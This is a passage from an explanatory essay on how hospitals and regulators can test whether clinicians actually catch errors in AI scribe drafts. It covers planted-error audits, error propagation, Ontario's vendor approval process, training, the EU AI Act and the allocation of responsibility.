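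Comparing the drafts with the recordings would distinguish between the two explanations for a high edit rate. An edit doesn't prove that the draft was wrong, because the editor may be mistaken. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI and people extracted data on hospital quality from records, and human error caused nearly half of the disagreements.

Editing habits varied widely in Taylor's data, but setting every doctor the same editing target would be a mistake, because doctors could meet it by rewording sentences that were already correct.

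A doctor with a low edit rate and few errors may still not be reading her notes. If the AI's drafts are good enough, her signed notes will be good whether she reads them or not, and the hospital will find out that she isn't reading them only when the tool gets worse.

### Planting errors to test vigilance

A more direct test is to put known errors into some drafts and count how many the doctor corrects. Good drafts contain too few errors for an ordinary audit to detect the loss of vigilance that AHRQ and others warn about. Airports use a similar method with security staff, sometimes adding fictional weapons to X-ray images of bags.

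Biro and colleagues planted errors in a simulation, but there appears to be no published study of planted errors in live clinical drafting. The main danger is that a doctor will miss a planted error. The software would then have to remove it before the note enters the record, and even that may be too late if she has already ordered a drug because of it. Doctors may also read less carefully if they learn that the software corrects what they miss, and some may resent their employer for trying to trick them.

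Planted errors are better for testing a clinic's system than for ranking its doctors. Suppose a clinic plants one error in every 100 drafts and each doctor signs 100 notes a week. After 20 weeks, a doctor who has caught 10 of the 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from 30% to 70%. But 50 doctors would provide 200 tests in four weeks, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a large improvement from a new review screen.

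A safer option is to test doctors outside the live record, using old drafts with patients' identifying details removed. The clinic could delete true facts from some drafts to see whether doctors notice the omissions. Doctors would know they were being tested and would probably read more carefully than usual, so a poor result would be more informative than a good one. They also couldn't rely on their memory of the visit, so each draft would need a recording or transcript.

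### What happens to an error after sign-off

In their February 2026 editorial *AI Scribes*, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro call scribes a "gateway technology", because what a scribe records determines what information other clinicians and software later receive. They argue that researchers should measure harm to patients as well as time saved. In August 2026, Sorin and Klang replied in *AI Scribe Safety* that researchers should follow errors after the doctor signs the note, since other people may copy, summarise or code it, and other AI tools may use it as input.

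Suppose the patient in the opening example falls a month later and goes to hospital. A doctor there restarts the blood pressure tablet because it is still on her medication list, and includes it in the discharge letter. An AI summary then draws on the visit note, the hospital record and the letter. The tablet looks well established because all three documents include it, but they are repeating the same mistake.

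If her record leaves out her brother's bowel cancer, a program that searches the records for patients who need earlier screening can't pick her out, and nobody is likely to notice that her name is missing.

Sorin and Klang don't measure how often any of this happens. Clinicians were spreading errors by copying old notes long before they had AI scribes, and Coiera and Fraile-Navarro add that scribes may prevent some errors by making doctors less tired. Later readers can also correct a mistake, especially if they go through the medicines with the patient. To measure the harm, researchers could take serious errors from an audit of old notes and trace whether anyone copied each one, corrected it or treated the patient differently because of it.

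### Testing a tool before launch

A hospital can find some errors before a tool affects any patient. Poursoltan and colleagues describe "silent deployment", in which the tool drafts from real cases but clinicians don't see the drafts. Reviewers can then check how the tool performs with local patients. Silent deployment can't show how many errors clinicians will catch, because they aren't using the drafts.

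In *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*, Gleason, Kidu and colleagues (2026) at Johns Hopkins built a separate system for testing AI-drafted replies to patients. They loaded it with 6,941 messages from the accounts of 497 older patients. They noticed that the AI sometimes wrote long, generic replies that missed the patient's concern, and clinicians who saw the system wanted more information about each patient. The study showed that such a system is practical but did not measure the accuracy of the drafts.

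Testing is of little use if poor results don't affect the decision to buy. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how the province approved 20 vendors of AI scribes. Each vendor submitted notes from the same two simulated recordings, and evaluators found inaccuracies in the notes of all 20. Twelve scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and nine invented information.

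Accuracy counted for 20 of the 530 available points, while a presence in Ontario counted for 159. A vendor needed 371 points for approval, so it could score zero for accuracy and still be approved. Vendors also produced the notes without supervision, so they could have run the recordings several times and submitted the best result.

The consultant Will Falk told Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that the findings concern 2024-era scribes, and that clinicians are expected to review the notes in every serious deployment. Newer scribes may well be better. But doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation missed most of the planted errors, so buyers shouldn't rely on review to make up for an inaccurate tool.

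Giving accuracy more weight wouldn't have been enough, because two recordings are too few to test a scribe. A scribe that makes a serious error in 5.3% of drafts has a 90% chance of making none in two drafts. A hospital would do better to build a larger set of recordings with known facts and rerun them at regular intervals. Atiku cites an NHS test centre which found that scribes' accuracy changed over time as suppliers updated them. Rerunning the recordings only when the version number changes may not work, since Fox and colleagues could not get a version number for any of the three scribes they tested.

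### What training can change

There is little evidence that the courses organisations often offer in response to these problems help people catch errors. Wrong advice still misled the AI-trained physicians in Qazi's trial, and the most successful training in Skitka's experiment reduced only commission errors. In the law-school test experiment, people who reported knowing more about AI were no better at judging their own scores.

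Usage guides may help people save time. Teachers in the English ChatGPT trial had one, but the researchers tested the guide and ChatGPT together, so we can't tell how much of the time saving came from the guide. In the Turkish trial, an hour of training did not prevent the fall in pupils' motivation.

Voluntary courses may also reach few people. The Auditor General of Ontario found that only 1,800 of 55,000 provincial public servants had completed the province's course on responsible AI use. According to Atiku, official documents treat training as necessary but don't consistently specify what staff should be able to do afterwards or when they should retrain.

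A more promising course would have doctors review drafts with planted errors, state how confident they are in each draft, and then see what they missed. Teachers could do the same with worksheets. This would give them feedback they rarely get at work. To find out whether the course helps, a hospital could train a randomly chosen half of its staff first and compare the errors in both groups' signed notes several months later.

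### The rules in late 2026

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits and override their output. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the systems, which the Act calls automation bias.

Most drafting tools are probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act. In education, the high-risk uses include deciding admissions, evaluating what pupils have learned and monitoring exams. This list may cover a tool that marks pupils' work, but it doesn't cover a lesson planner. An AI scribe is high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an independent assessment under EU law.

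The original Act set starting dates of August 2026 for the listed high-risk uses and August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so hospitals and schools should check the current timetable before relying on Article 14.

Atiku reports that NHS England considers an AI scribe likely to be a medical device if it summarises, but unlikely to be one if it only transcribes speech, because users can easily verify a transcript. NHS England also warns about automation bias and requires each organisation that adopts a scribe to appoint a clinical safety officer and monitor the tool.

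Medical regulators and safety bodies mostly hold the clinician responsible. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care makes clinicians responsible for the quality and accuracy of an AI scribe's summaries. The Medical Council of New Zealand does not accept AI as a substitute for clinical judgement, and Manitoba's medical regulator requires doctors to verify AI-generated content before it enters the record.

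Ontario's privacy commissioner goes further and says the software itself should flag notes that nobody has reviewed and prevent their disclosure until someone has. This would stop unread drafts from being shared by accident, but not drafts that a doctor has signed after a quick look.

England's Department for Education holds both the person who produced a document and their organisation responsible for its quality, whatever tools they used. A head teacher who encourages staff to use AI therefore can't leave all the checking to them.

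### Does responsibility make review feasible?

Atiku calls the official approach a "drafting fiction". He means that institutions treat AI text as provisional until a clinician approves it, but seldom specify how long a proper review should take or what the clinician should compare the note with. If the hospital doesn't provide the time and tools for review, the clinician takes the blame for errors she had little chance of catching.

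BMJ Future Health (2026) calls it a "fragile assumption" that clinicians can care for patients and reliably correct complex AI systems at the same time. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh, 2026) argues that human oversight is more symbolic reassurance than real protection. The researcher Ratwani says in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* that people are generally bad at tasks that demand constant vigilance.

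Responsibility alone is a weak safeguard, as critics argue. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect in Mosier and colleagues' experiment. The Auditor General of Ontario recommends that AI scribes require users to confirm they have reviewed each note. This would record who approved the note, but a doctor could still tick the box without reading it.

Review can still be useful and is sometimes practical. It removed most of the clinically significant errors from speech-recognition notes in research cited by *For the record*.

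A doctor may also have enough time to review a draft, if her employer doesn't take that time away. Editing a draft took about 4.5 minutes in simulations. UCSF physicians with a scribe still spent 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour on documentation, which is nearly nine minutes per patient for a doctor who sees two an hour. If her clinic books a third patient each hour without allowing more time for notes, she has less than six minutes for each patient's documentation, and the review is the easiest part to cut.

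A fairer rule would hold the doctor responsible for errors that a competent colleague would catch in the time available, and hold the hospital responsible for choosing the tool, protecting that time and auditing the results. Tests with planted errors could help show what a competent colleague would catch. If nine out of ten doctors miss a certain kind of error under normal conditions, the hospital needs to change the tool or how doctors check its drafts, because disciplining the one doctor whose patient was harmed won't protect the next patient.
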